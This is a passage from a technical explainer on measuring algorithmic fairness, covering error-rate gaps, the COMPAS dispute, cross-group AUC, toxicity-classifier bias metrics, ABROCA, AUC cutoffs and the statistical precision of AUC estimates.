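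Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this point and call label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". How much label bias matters depends on the outcome being predicted. They cite evidence that minorities who commit drug crimes are more likely to be arrested than white people who commit the same crimes. For violent offences, the racial distribution of arrests is in line with what victims report. In lending, a missed payment is itself the event the bank wants to predict. Base rates are therefore a better defence of a gap in some fields than in others, and anyone using that defence first has to check the labels against an outside source.

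### Who bears the errors

The second dispute is about whom to compare. Equalized odds compares people with the same outcome rather than people with the same risk. The reason, according to Kleinberg and colleagues, is that the negatives in the higher-scoring group have done nothing to warrant their higher scores.

Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk label lengthens a sentence by a fixed amount, the difference in average sentence between the two groups' non-reoffenders is that amount times the gap in false positive rates. If the label adds 12 months, people in group A who are never rearrested serve 7.2 extra months on average, and those in group B serve 1.7. The difference is the same whether the gap comes from faulty scores or accurate ones. A legislature could reasonably respond by reducing the penalty without changing the model.

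But the FPR is an imperfect measure of that burden. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start to pursue minor drug offences in one community. Suppose this brings 500 more members of group A before the court, all with a score of 0.2. The court still wrongly flags the same 300 people, but the number of negatives rises from 500 to 900, so the FPR falls from 60% to 33% even though the group is worse off.

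In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) takes a position between the two sides. Hellman compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which is 6 to 1 in group A and 2 to 3 in group B, and argues that a difference in this ratio is not unfair in itself but is an important reason to suspect unfairness. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) turns a similar idea into a test that allows a larger error-rate gap where base rates differ more and weighs balanced errors against overall welfare.

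Lay opinion also seems to depend on context. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate hypothetical cancer-prediction models. They preferred equal accuracy for two races when they had no information about group differences. When they learned that models trained separately on each race differed in accuracy, they often rated a joint model that kept the difference as fairer. This is weak evidence about error-rate gaps, because the survey asked about accuracy and participants were recruited largely through technical mailing lists and data-science groups.

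### Finding the source of a gap

Leaving biased labels aside, a gap at a shared threshold can have three sources: different base rates, miscalibration for one group, or a weaker signal, meaning that the model's inputs reveal less about one group's outcomes. The table compares group A with four others, all at a threshold of 0.5:

| Group | Scores | Base rate | AUC | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
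| A | 75% score 0.6, 25% score 0.2 | 50% | 0.65 | 60% | 10% |
| B, lower base rate | 25% score 0.6, 75% score 0.2 | 30% | 0.68 | 14% | 50% |
| D, miscalibrated | same risks as A, every score 0.15 too low | 50% | 0.65 | 0% | 100% |
| E, weaker signal | 50% score 0.6, 50% score 0.4 | 50% | 0.60 | 40% | 40% |
| F, signal elsewhere | 25% score 0.8, 75% score 0.4 | 50% | 0.65 | 10% | 60% |

**Miscalibration** is the easiest to detect. It can be found by counting how many people in each group with a given score turn out positive, especially near the threshold. In group D, 60% of the people who score 0.45 are positive. COMPAS, which does not take gender into account, is also miscalibrated. In Broward County, about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with 65% of men. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found a similar problem when they removed race from their diabetes model. A nominal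 threshold of 1.5% then worked like a threshold of 1% for White patients and 3% for Asian patients.

The same check can distinguish a faulty upward shift from one that reflects a real difference in base rates, as in the example from Hardt and colleagues.

**Base rates** explain the gap if it disappears once the groups have the same mix of people. If the court weights group A's members so that only a quarter of them score 0.6, group A's FPR becomes 14% and its FNR 50%, the same as group B's. Pfohl and colleagues generalized this comparison by weighting the whole population to match a group's features, outcomes or scores. They tried it on American census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. Differences in features explained much of the gap in performance when the model predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, but generally not when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance.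 For insurance, adding race and ethnicity to the model improved predictions for nearly every group.

A score that leaves out useful information can pass both of these checks. Suppose a bank scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white applicants in each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to reject nearly all creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-default areas. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by district. Weighting by neighbourhood would remove the error-rate gap and wrongly suggest that the mix of applicants explains it. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method also cannot distinguish a poorly fitted model from a real difference between populations. The better test is to add information, or fit a separate model for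 the group, and see whether the predictions improve.

A weaker signal can lower the FPR rather than raise it. It draws scores towards the group's base rate, so if that rate is below the threshold, fewer people in the group are flagged, both correctly and incorrectly. This is why blurring the scores of Black defendants reduced their FPR in the Broward County experiment.

AUC is little help in any of these cases. Group D has the same AUC as group A, and group B's is slightly higher even though the model misses half of its positives. A signal that is weaker throughout usually lowers a group's AUC, as in group E, but there the AUC drops only from 0.65 to 0.60 while the FNR quadruples. In group F, the inputs pick out a few high-risk people instead of a few low-risk ones. Its AUC and base rate are the same as group A's and its scores are just as well calibrated, but its FNR is 60% instead of 10%.

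## Can fairness versions of AUC reveal the gap?

Researchers have proposed several measures that, like AUC, need no threshold but compare groups in ways that separate group AUCs cannot. Some can reveal that a gap exists and which group is worse off. None gives the size of the gap at the threshold in use, and each misses large gaps in some models.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over equal AUCs concerns COMPAS, a ten-point risk score made by Northpointe (now equivant). In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County and checked who reoffended within two years. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", and ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted anything higher as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

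| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to score above "low". When the reporters counted only scores of 8 to 10, the ratio rose to three. One would expect the ratio to grow with the threshold if one group's scores were shifted upwards.

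Northpointe analysed the same data and, in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, rejected the conclusion that the scores were racially biased. It argued that COMPAS had predictive parity and "accuracy equity", meaning that the group AUCs were equal. ProPublica's own analysis had found that concordance was nearly the same for both groups, at 62.3% for Black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants. Concordance is a measure related to AUC that counts correctly ranked pairs and allows for how long each person was followed.

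ProPublica's counts alone are enough to check both sides' claims. If the flag is treated as a score with only two values, the area under its ROC curve is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, as in the previous section. That gives 0.64 for both Black and white defendants, although the FPR is almost twice as high for Black defendants. Their TPR is also about 20 points higher, and the two differences cancel in the AUC.

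### Comparing one group's positives with another's negatives

Group AUCs never compare a Black defendant with a white one. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed the cross-group AUC (xAUC) to fill that hole:

xAUC(a, b) = the chance that a random positive from group a scores above a random negative from group b.

Any two groups have two xAUCs, one in each direction, and a difference between them is the warning sign. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula is the same as for AUC, except that the positives' mean and variance come from one group and the negatives' from the other.

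In the second section's example, groups A and B have the same normal score distributions, except that everybody in B scores 0.5 higher. Both group AUCs are 0.80. But a positive from B outscores a negative from A in 88% of pairs, while a positive from A outscores a negative from B in only 69%. xAUC reveals the shift because it compares unadjusted scores, just as a shared threshold does.

ProPublica's counts give a similar result. With a two-valued flag, the xAUC is (1 + TPR of one group − FPR of the other)/2. It is 0.74 for Black reoffenders against white non-reoffenders, but 0.54, barely better than chance, for white reoffenders against Black non-reoffenders. The disparity shows up in xAUC but not in AUC because the group AUCs differ by half of (TPR gap − FPR gap), while the xAUCs differ by half of (TPR gap + FPR gap). The gaps here are 20 and 21 points in the same direction, so they nearly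 cancel in the AUC difference but add up in the xAUC difference.

Kallus and Zhou trained their own logistic regression on the Broward County records, including age and prior arrests, instead of using the ten-point scores. They tested it on held-out defendants. Their positive class is people who did *not* reoffend, so a high score is good for the defendant, unlike a high COMPAS score.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
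|---|---|---|
| Group AUC | 0.737 | 0.701 |
| xAUC, own positives against the other group's negatives | 0.604 | 0.813 |

The model ranked white defendants who did not reoffend as safer than Black reoffenders in 81% of pairs, but it ranked Black defendants who did not reoffend as safer than white reoffenders in only 60%. The standard errors were about 0.02, so chance cannot explain the difference. Someone who looked only at the group AUCs would have concluded that the model worked slightly better for Black defendants.

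Kallus and Zhou also counted, for each reoffender, how many non-reoffenders of the other race the model correctly ranked as safer. In one split of the data, the model ranked 15 white reoffenders as safer than nearly every Black defendant who did not reoffend. Replacing the logistic regression with RankBoost, an algorithm designed to rank positives above negatives, made little difference. With RankBoost, the group AUCs were 0.745 and 0.703, and the xAUCs were 0.599 and 0.827.

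Their heart-disease example is clearer because the model's AUC was 0.768 for both men and women. The model was trained on data from the Framingham study, which followed people to see who developed coronary heart disease within ten years. Yet a man who developed the disease scored higher than a healthy woman in about 80% of pairs, while a woman who developed it scored higher than a healthy man in 74%. If a clinic offered preventive care to the people with the highest scores, it would tend to overlook women who needed it.

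A difference between xAUCs is open to the same objection as a difference between error rates, because accurate scores can produce it when base rates differ. In the previous section's example, where every defendant scored either 0.2 or 0.6 and all the scores were exactly right, the xAUCs are 0.88 and 0.45. A positive from the group with the lower base rate has less than an even chance of outscoring a negative from the other group. Kallus and Zhou's COMPAS model was well calibrated for both races. They acknowledge that anyone who objects to an xAUC gap where base rates differ assumes that innocent people of each race should face similar risks of misranking, whatever the rates of offending.

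For the same reason, they are doubtful about correcting scores to equalise the xAUCs. They show how to do it by stretching the disadvantaged group's scores without changing their order. On the COMPAS data, this brought the xAUCs to 0.724 and 0.716 and lowered overall AUC by only about 0.01. But if the original scores are calibrated, stretching one group's scores gives different scores to people from different groups who have the same risk.

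Crossing curves are a more basic problem for xAUC. Group C from the second section has the same negatives as group A but more widely spread positives, so each xAUC equals one of the group AUCs. All four numbers are 0.80, so anyone who checked only these would find no disparity between the groups.

Even when xAUC detects a gap between groups, it does not measure how large the gap is at the threshold in use. The xAUC values of 88% for group A and 69% for group B do not depend on the threshold, but the FPR gap between the groups varies widely as the threshold changes.

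### Measures for toxicity classifiers

The developers of Perspective, which scores online comments for toxicity, reached nearly the same idea after a flawed first attempt. In 2018 Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google unit, proposed *pinned AUC*. To calculate it for a word such as "gay", they built a test set in which half of the comments contained the word and half were a random sample of all comments, then took the AUC of the whole set. If the model scored comments with the word too high, some harmless comments containing it would outrank toxic comments from the random sample, and the AUC would fall.

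A year later, largely the same team advised against using pinned AUC. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) took the balanced set of template sentences described earlier and randomly deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay", without changing the model. Averaged over 100 such deletions, the pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, as if the model had become less biased.

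The AUC of a mixture is a weighted average of the AUCs for four kinds of pair, because the toxic comment and the harmless comment can each come from either half. Only pairs of a harmless comment with the word and a toxic one from the general sample reveal an upward shift. They make up a quarter of all pairs in the balanced set but only about a sixth after the deletion, so the lowest of the four AUCs gets less weight.

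Real data would distort the measure further. In the team's published collection of 1.8 million real comments, 28% of those mentioning homosexuality were toxic, compared with 8% overall. At those rates, the revealing pairs would make up about a tenth of all pairs. Pinned AUC would therefore understate the bias most for identities that people often attack online.

The replacement was to report the parts separately. In the paper that contains the Perspective results described earlier, Borkan and colleagues define three AUCs for each identity, using the word "background" for all comments that do not mention it:

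| Measure | Toxic comments from | Harmless comments from | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the identity group | the identity group | the model ranks poorly within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | the background | the identity group | the group's scores are too high, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | the background's opposite, the identity group | the background | the group's scores are too low, so false negatives are likely |

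The subgroup AUC is a group AUC, and the BPSN and BNSP AUCs are the xAUCs between the identity group and everybody else. Unlike a single number, they show the direction of a shift. In the early version of Perspective, template sentences with "gay" had a BPSN AUC of 0.57 and a BNSP AUC of 1.0, so their scores were too high. Sentences with "straight" had a BPSN AUC of 1.0 and a BNSP AUC of 0.94, so their scores were slightly too low.

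Some of that advantage is lost if the results are merged again. The organisers of a Kaggle competition on toxicity models combined the AUCs of nine identity groups into a generalized mean. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) describes the competition's metrics, including this mean, and treats BPSN AUC as a stronger test than subgroup AUC when the aim is to reduce false positives.

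All three AUCs compare toxic comments with harmless ones: BNSP AUC, for instance, pairs the group's toxic comments with harmless comments from the background. A shift that is too small to put such pairs in the wrong order therefore escapes them. To detect smaller shifts, Borkan and colleagues added two measures that compare like with like. The *positive average equality gap* uses only toxic comments:

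positive gap = ½ − the chance that a toxic comment from the background outscores a toxic comment from the group.

The negative gap is the same calculation for harmless comments. Both gaps range from −0.5 to 0.5, and a positive value means the group's scores tend to be higher.

These gaps make Perspective look worse than the AUCs do. In the early version, sentences with "bisexual" had a high BPSN AUC of 0.97 but a negative gap of 0.35, meaning that a harmless sentence with the word outscored a harmless sentence without it in 85% of pairs. For "homosexual", retraining more than doubled the BPSN AUC but lowered the negative gap only from 0.50 to 0.45, so harmless sentences with the word still outscored other harmless sentences in 95% of pairs. A website that used a high threshold might therefore see few false positives, while one that sent every mildly suspicious comment to a moderator could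 still see a large gap in false positives.

The retraining also worked less well on real comments than on templates. It improved most of the results for comments under 100 characters, where the developers had added most of the new training data, but changed the results much less across comments of all lengths.

All five measures can miss a difference between groups. Suppose harmless comments have scores spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.3 in the background and between 0.1 and 0.4 in the identity group. Toxic comments score between 0.7 and 0.8 in the background and between 0.6 and 0.9 in the group, also spread evenly. Every toxic comment outscores every harmless one, so the three AUCs are 1. For each type of comment, the two ranges have the same midpoint, so both gaps are 0. Yet a threshold of 0.35 flags a sixth of the group's harmless comments and none of the background's. Borkan and colleagues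 include a similar pattern in their simulated examples, and they warn that different thresholds can give different results even for a model that passes their tests.

### The area between the curves

In education research, a popular measure addresses crossing curves directly. Gardner, Brooks and Baker proposed the Absolute Between-ROC Area (ABROCA) in 2019 for models that predict outcomes such as which students will drop out. It is the total area between two groups' ROC curves:

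ABROCA = ∫ |TPR of group 1 − TPR of group 2| d(FPR), for FPRs from 0 to 1.

Taking the absolute value stops a lead at low FPRs from cancelling a lead at high ones. But the formula compares the groups at the same FPR, not at the same threshold, so ABROCA is zero whenever two groups share a curve, even if they reach each point on it at very different thresholds. The three normal groups show the trade-off with xAUC:

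| | A and B (shifted scores) | A and C (crossing curves) |
|---|---|---|
| Group AUCs | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| xAUCs | 0.69 and 0.88 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| ABROCA | 0 | 0.07 |
| FPRs at a threshold of 2 | 2% and 7% | 2% and 2% |
| TPRs at a threshold of 2 | 21% and 38% | 21% and 48% |

Reporting both xAUC and ABROCA would reveal both of these problems. Neither metric would reveal the difference in the toxicity example with wider score ranges, because both groups have a perfect ROC curve there.

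ABROCA is also small for groups A and C, because the largest differences between their curves lie in a narrow range of low FPRs. A value of 0.07 is also hard to distinguish from chance. In *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers and Baker (2025) simulated pairs of equally large groups whose true ROC curves were identical, with an AUC of 0.8, so the correct ABROCA was always zero. They fitted a model, computed ABROCA on a held-out test set and repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each sample size.

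| Cases in the test set | Median ABROCA with no true difference |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

With 100 test cases, the typical result for two groups that the model treats identically is slightly higher than the true value for groups A and C. Sampling error makes any two estimated curves diverge a little, and because ABROCA ignores the sign of each difference, these errors add up instead of cancelling. The middle 95% of the simulated values at that sample size started at 0.03, so it excluded zero. The problem was worse when one group or one outcome made up 90% of the cases, as often happens with minority students or with dropout.

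When the true AUCs were far apart, ABROCA was close to the difference between them, partly because the true curves in the simulation differed only in overall height and did not cross. In such cases, ABROCA adds little to a comparison of AUCs. It could add something when the AUCs are close, but Borchers and Baker found that it was most prone to inflated values in those cases.

Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, therefore developed a significance test. None of the standard distributions he tried fitted the values ABROCA takes by chance, so the test generates its own distribution. It randomly shuffles the group labels many times, recalculates ABROCA after each shuffle and counts how often the result exceeds the value for the real labels. If that happens in fewer than 5% of shuffles, the difference is statistically significant.

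The test needs a lot of data. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With 1,000 test cases split equally between two groups, the test reached that level only when the true AUCs differed by 0.1 or more. A difference of 0.05 required well over 2,000 cases. With a 90/10 split in groups or outcomes, the chance of detecting even a difference of 0.1 was still low with 2,000 cases, a size that test sets in higher-education studies rarely exceed. A non-significant result from such a study is therefore poor evidence that a model is fair.

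These simulations varied only the difference between the AUCs, so they don't show how much data the test would need to detect curves that cross but have equal areas, the case Gardner and colleagues designed ABROCA for. No amount of data would help the test detect shifted scores like those of groups A and B, because a larger sample would only bring ABROCA closer to zero.

### Training a model to meet the measures

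Even if a developer trains a model to equalise one of these AUCs, the groups' error rates may still differ at the thresholds that matter. Vogel and colleagues show that the AUC-based fairness conditions, including equal subgroup AUCs, BPSN AUCs and xAUCs, can all be written as weighted sums of five basic comparisons: one between the two groups' negatives, one between their positives, and three between AUCs that pair positives with negatives. Each condition equates areas, so, by the intersection result described earlier, it guarantees that the curves agree at some point but does not determine where.

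They tested the consequences by training small neural networks in three ways. The first maximised AUC alone. The second maximised AUC minus a penalty for any difference between two fairness AUCs. The third replaced that penalty with one for differences between the groups at specific points among the high scores. For the first point, they took the threshold that flags an eighth of the negatives in a reference group and measured how far the other group's FPR was from an eighth. They did the same for a quarter, then repeated both measurements for the positives.

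On the COMPAS data, the positives were reoffenders and the reference group was defendants who were not African-American. The second method used a version of the BPSN condition, which requires each group's non-reoffenders to be equally likely to rank below a random reoffender. On the Adult census dataset, the positives were people earning over $50,000, the reference group was women, and the condition was equal xAUCs.

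| Data and training method | Overall AUC | Difference between the fairness AUCs | FPR gap at 1/8 and 1/4, in points | TPR gap at 1/8 and 1/4, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, AUC alone | 0.72 | 0.20 | 26 and 32 | 29 and 29 |
| COMPAS, equal BPSN AUCs | 0.71 | 0.00 | 6 and 3 | 2 and 6 |
| COMPAS, chosen points | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Adult, AUC alone | 0.91 | 0.16 | 31 and 36 | 2 and 6 |
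| Adult, equal xAUCs | 0.89 | 0.02 | 9 and 17 | 6 and 14 |
| Adult, chosen points | 0.87 | 0.07 | 6 and 1 | 0 and 2 |

On COMPAS, equalising the AUCs removed most of the gap. The model trained on AUC alone had an FPR of 57% for Black defendants at the threshold where its FPR for other defendants was 25%. With the AUC condition, the difference fell to 3 points. At the higher threshold, in the range where a court might deny bail, the difference was still 6 points even though the two fairness AUCs were equal.

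The Adult results are more troubling for AUC-based conditions. At the lower threshold, equalising the xAUCs reduced the FPR gap but still left it at 17 points, and it more than doubled the TPR gap, from 6 points to 14. Before the xAUCs were equalised, low-earning men scored much higher than low-earning women. Afterwards they still scored higher, but high-earning women now also scored higher than high-earning men. These two differences affect the xAUCs in opposite directions, and the training had balanced one against the other. The model trained at chosen points had a larger difference between its xAUCs, 0.07 compared with 0.02, but smaller gaps at every point in the table. Someone choosing between the two models by xAUC would therefore have picked the one with larger gaps at those thresholds.

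Constraining only two points aligned the groups across the whole top quarter of the curves on both datasets. Vogel and colleagues prove that aligning the groups at chosen points also keeps them close between those points, provided the score distributions have no very flat or very steep parts, and that closer spacing gives a tighter guarantee. The constraints lowered overall AUC by 0.02 on COMPAS and 0.04 on Adult.

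The method does not always succeed. On data about which bank customers would open a term deposit, with groups defined by age, the model trained on AUC alone had a TPR gap of only 4 percentage points at the quarter mark. Equalising the xAUCs raised the gap to 37, and constraining the chosen points still left it at 21. The developer also has to know roughly where the threshold will be, which threshold-free measures were meant to make unnecessary.

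## Why is an AUC above 0.8 weak evidence of fairness?

An *AUC cutoff* is a value of AUC, such as 0.7 or 0.8, above which people call a model acceptable. An AUC above the cutoff shows that the model ranks positives above negatives fairly well in the test data as a whole. It shows little about a small group, whose cases have almost no weight in the overall figure, and nothing about the errors at any particular threshold. AUC can also vary by several hundredths with the size of the sample and the kinds of people in it, so reporting it to two decimal places overstates its precision.

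### Where the cutoffs come from

One widely used set of labels for AUC comes from *Applied Logistic Regression*, a textbook by Hosmer, Lemeshow and Sturdivant. *Discrimination and calibration of models predicting risk*, a University of Vermont blog post, lists them as poor below 0.7, acceptable from 0.7 to 0.8, excellent from 0.8 to 0.9 and outstanding above 0.9. Medical papers repeat these labels as common knowledge. *Clinical and demographic predictors of the need for pharmacotherapy*, about newborns in drug withdrawal, states that researchers generally consider 0.7 to 0.8 acceptable and 0.8 to 0.9 excellent. *Predicting death* (Siontis, 2011) acknowledges that there are "no absolute thresholds" but still gives a version of the usual ones, with "very good" above 0.80 and "excellent" above 0.90.

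The labels given to AUC values conflict. Medical papers also use a scale on which 0.65 is "poor" and another on which it is "acceptable". Outside medicine, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues found a 2020 report for the US Department of Education's research arm that called an AUC of 0.70 or more "a strong model fit". They also quote HireVue, which sells hiring assessments and wrote in 2021 that a model with an AUC above 0.60 can tell two classes apart "fairly well", although the textbook would rate a model with an AUC of 0.65 as poor.

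The education report cited Rice and Harris's *Comparing Effect Sizes in Follow-Up Studies* (2005) for its cutoff. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, a reply by Baker, Bosch and colleagues to Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, found no recommended cutoff in Rice and Harris's paper. The reply attributes the mistake to Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, but they had only described what the education report cited, so the mistake seems to be the report's.

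What Rice and Harris provide is a table for comparing results across studies that use different measures of effect size. One of these is Cohen's d, the distance between two averages in standard deviations. If positives and negatives have normally distributed scores with the same spread, then

AUC = Φ(d/√2).

Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 "large", and it converts to an AUC of 0.71. That may be why 0.70 came to count as strong, although the education report's reasoning is not on record. A decision tool with a d of 0.8 can still be weak, because a court that used it and kept its FPR to 5% would identify only 20% of the positives.

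*Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings* (Desmarais and Singh, 2013) grades 19 American tools as poor, fair, good or excellent at predicting reoffending, and government reports on criminal justice sometimes use its labels. The guide gives little support for using a grade as evidence of fairness. Desmarais and Singh could compare results by race for only two of the tools, and concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that the tools worked equally well for different groups of offenders. One of the two was COMPAS, which they graded "good" for both Black and white offenders. ProPublica later found the large error-rate gap in its scores.

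Desmarais and Singh also noted that very few studies had checked calibration. *Predictive Validity Performance Indicators in Violence Risk Assessment* (Singh, 2013) describes AUC as an incomplete picture of how well a tool predicts because it does not measure calibration.

All these scales use round-number cutoffs, and none accounts for who bears the errors or how much harm they do. Even Baker and colleagues, who defend AUC in general, write that there is no good reason to pick a value in advance as "good enough" for every data set, because a hospital that must not miss a disease and an agency that must avoid false alarms need different things from a model.

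### How little a small group counts

An overall AUC, like pinned AUC, is a weighted average of group AUCs and cross-group AUCs. Kallus and Zhou give the weights. For each combination of a group a for the positive and a group b for the negative, the average includes the term

(a's share of the positives) × (b's share of the negatives) × (the chance that a positive from a outscores a negative from b).

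A group's own AUC has a weight in the overall AUC equal to the group's share of the positives times its share of the negatives. If a group makes up 10% of each, the weight is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If it makes up 3% of each, the weight is 0.09%.

Suppose a court's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In the majority group, negatives average 0 and positives average 1.466, which gives an AUC of 0.85. The minority group makes up 10% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. Its negatives average 0.6 and its positives average 0.778, so its AUC is 0.55, barely better than chance.

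| Positive from | Negative from | Share of all pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Majority | 81% | 85% |
| Majority | Minority | 9% | 73% |
| Minority | Majority | 9% | 71% |
| Minority | Minority | 1% | 55% |
| Everyone | Everyone | 100% | 82% |

The overall AUC is 0.82, which the textbook labels "excellent". It would have been 0.85 if the minority's scores had followed the same distributions as the majority's. So the model hardly works for the minority, who are one person in ten, but this lowers the overall AUC by less than 0.03. Nearly all of that loss comes from the cross-group pairs, and only 0.003 comes from the minority's own AUC.

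At a threshold of 1, the court wrongly flags 34% of the minority's negatives and 16% of the majority's. It correctly flags 41% of the minority's positives and 68% of the majority's. The minority therefore has higher rates of both kinds of error, which a difference in base rates alone could not explain. The court could not learn this from the AUC of 0.82.

Far more extreme cases are possible. Suppose the majority's negatives all score below 20 and its positives all score above 80, while the minority's negatives all score 60 and its positives all score 40. The model ranks the minority exactly backwards, so the minority's AUC is 0. But every pair that includes a member of the majority is in the right order, and the overall AUC is 0.99. With a threshold of 50, the court would make no mistakes about the majority but would be wrong about everyone in the minority.

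Group size is not the only problem, because an overall AUC can also be high when the model does badly in every group. Take two groups of equal size, with base rates of 80% and 20%, and a model that has learned nothing except which group a person belongs to. It gives everybody in the first group a higher score than anybody in the second, and orders people at random within each group. Both group AUCs are 0.50. The four kinds of pair contribute as follows:

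- Both people come from the first group in 16% of pairs, and the model gets half of them right.
- Both come from the second group in another 16%, and it again gets half right.
- In 64%, the positive comes from the first group and the negative from the second, and it gets all of them right.
- In the remaining 4%, the positive comes from the second group and the negative from the first, and it gets all of them wrong.

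The total is 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.64 + 0, or 0.80. A court that set its threshold between the two groups' scores would flag everyone in the first group and no one in the second, so the FPRs would be 100% and 0%. With base rates of 85% and 15%, the overall AUC would be 0.85. Real base rates rarely differ that much, but with smaller differences, a model's overall AUC can still come, to a lesser extent, from telling the groups apart rather than telling people apart within them.

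### When every group passes

Applying the 0.8 cutoff to each group separately would reject all three models above, since the minority's AUCs of 0.55 and 0 and the two AUCs of 0.50 are well below it. This is an improvement, because it rules out a model that has almost no signal for one of the groups.

An AUC above 0.8 does not specify the decision threshold, which the error rates depend on. In the earlier example of shifted scores, groups A and B have the same AUC, so both would pass or both would fail any AUC cutoff, even though their error rates differ. Raising the cutoff does not help, because even a perfect AUC in each group puts no limit on the gap between their error rates.

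A cutoff of 0.8 also ignores differences between AUCs above it. Suppose the negatives in two groups have the same normal distribution of scores, and the positives have that distribution shifted upward, by enough to give an AUC of 0.81 in the first group and 0.95 in the second. Both groups pass. At the threshold that gives each group a 5% FPR, the model finds 34% of the positives in the first group and 75% in the second. If a false negative means that a sick person goes without treatment, sick people in the first group are more than two and a half times as likely to go untreated.

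### How precise is an AUC of 0.80?

Developers estimate an AUC from a sample, and another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different figure. Hanley and McNeil published a formula for the standard error, which measures how much the estimate typically varies from sample to sample. Write θ for the AUC, P for the number of positives and N for the number of negatives:

SE = √{[θ(1 − θ) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (P × N)}.

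Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore the same random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. They are in the formula because the pairs are not independent. If one unusual positive happens to have a very low score, it spoils its pairs with all the negatives at once. Hanley and McNeil found that the result depends very little on the exact distribution of the scores, so two simple approximations are good enough:

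Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ).

Suppose a developer tests a model on 500 people, 50 of them positive, and gets an AUC of 0.80. Then Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and θ² is 0.64. The numerator is 0.16 + 49 × 0.0267 + 449 × 0.0711, or 33.4. Dividing by 50 × 450 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.039. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.72 to 0.88. On the textbook scale, the true value could be anywhere from the bottom of "acceptable" to nearly "outstanding". The developer would need an estimate of about 0.87 for the whole interval to lie above 0.80.

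(Anyone who wants to repeat the calculation should use the original formula. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues print it with the number of positives in both brackets. In this example, that version would give a standard error of 0.015 and make the estimate look more than twice as precise as it is.)

| Positives | Negatives | Standard error at an AUC of 0.80 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 0.123 | 0.56 to more than 1 |
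| 50 | 450 | 0.039 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| 50 | 4,500 | 0.038 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| 250 | 250 | 0.020 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 500 | 4,500 | 0.012 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

Increasing the number of negatives tenfold makes almost no difference to the precision of an AUC estimate if the number of positives stays at 50. The squared standard error is roughly (Q₁ − θ²)/N + (Q₂ − θ²)/P, where N is the number of negatives and P is the number of positives. With 450 negatives and 50 positives, the second term makes up 96% of the total, so precision depends mainly on the number of cases with the rarer outcome. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) reached a similar conclusion in simulations using mental-health records, where 0.92% of cases involved a suicide attempt. It found that AUC estimates were unreliable because the number of events was small. A rare event is therefore less of a problem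 in a very large data set, where even 1% of the cases can be thousands of people.

The first row of the table matters most for fairness. If a minority makes up a tenth of the 500 people, the developer has about five positives and 45 negatives from which to estimate its AUC. The interval runs from 0.56 to above 1. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the formula's symmetric interval no longer works with so few cases. Hanley and McNeil recommend an exact, asymmetric interval in such cases, but that would not make the estimate much more informative. A minority AUC of 0.80 from this sample could come from a model that barely works for the minority or from one that works almost perfectly.

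Ruling out a difference between two groups takes even more data. According to Hanley and McNeil, a study needs 463 positives and 463 negatives in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUCs of 0.80 and 0.85, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. As with ABROCA, a non-significant difference in a small sample is poor evidence that the groups are equal.

### The same model, different people

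A larger sample narrows the confidence interval, but only around the AUC for the population the sample represents. The same model can have a different AUC in another population, even if every score remains exactly right.

Suppose that a model scores 300 people, 100 each at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and that 10, 50 and 90 people in those respective groups turn out positive. The scores are perfectly calibrated and the AUC is 0.86. Another court sees only the more serious cases, those scored 0.5 or 0.9. Nobody's score or outcome has changed, but the AUC among these 200 people is 0.74, because the pairs that were easiest to rank are missing.

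Conversely, if the first court adds 300 people with a score and a true risk of zero, the AUC rises from 0.86 to 0.95. At a threshold of 0.5, the court still wrongly flags the same 60 people, although they now make up 13% of the negatives instead of 40%. A developer can therefore reach a required AUC by testing a model on a population with many people who are easy to classify.

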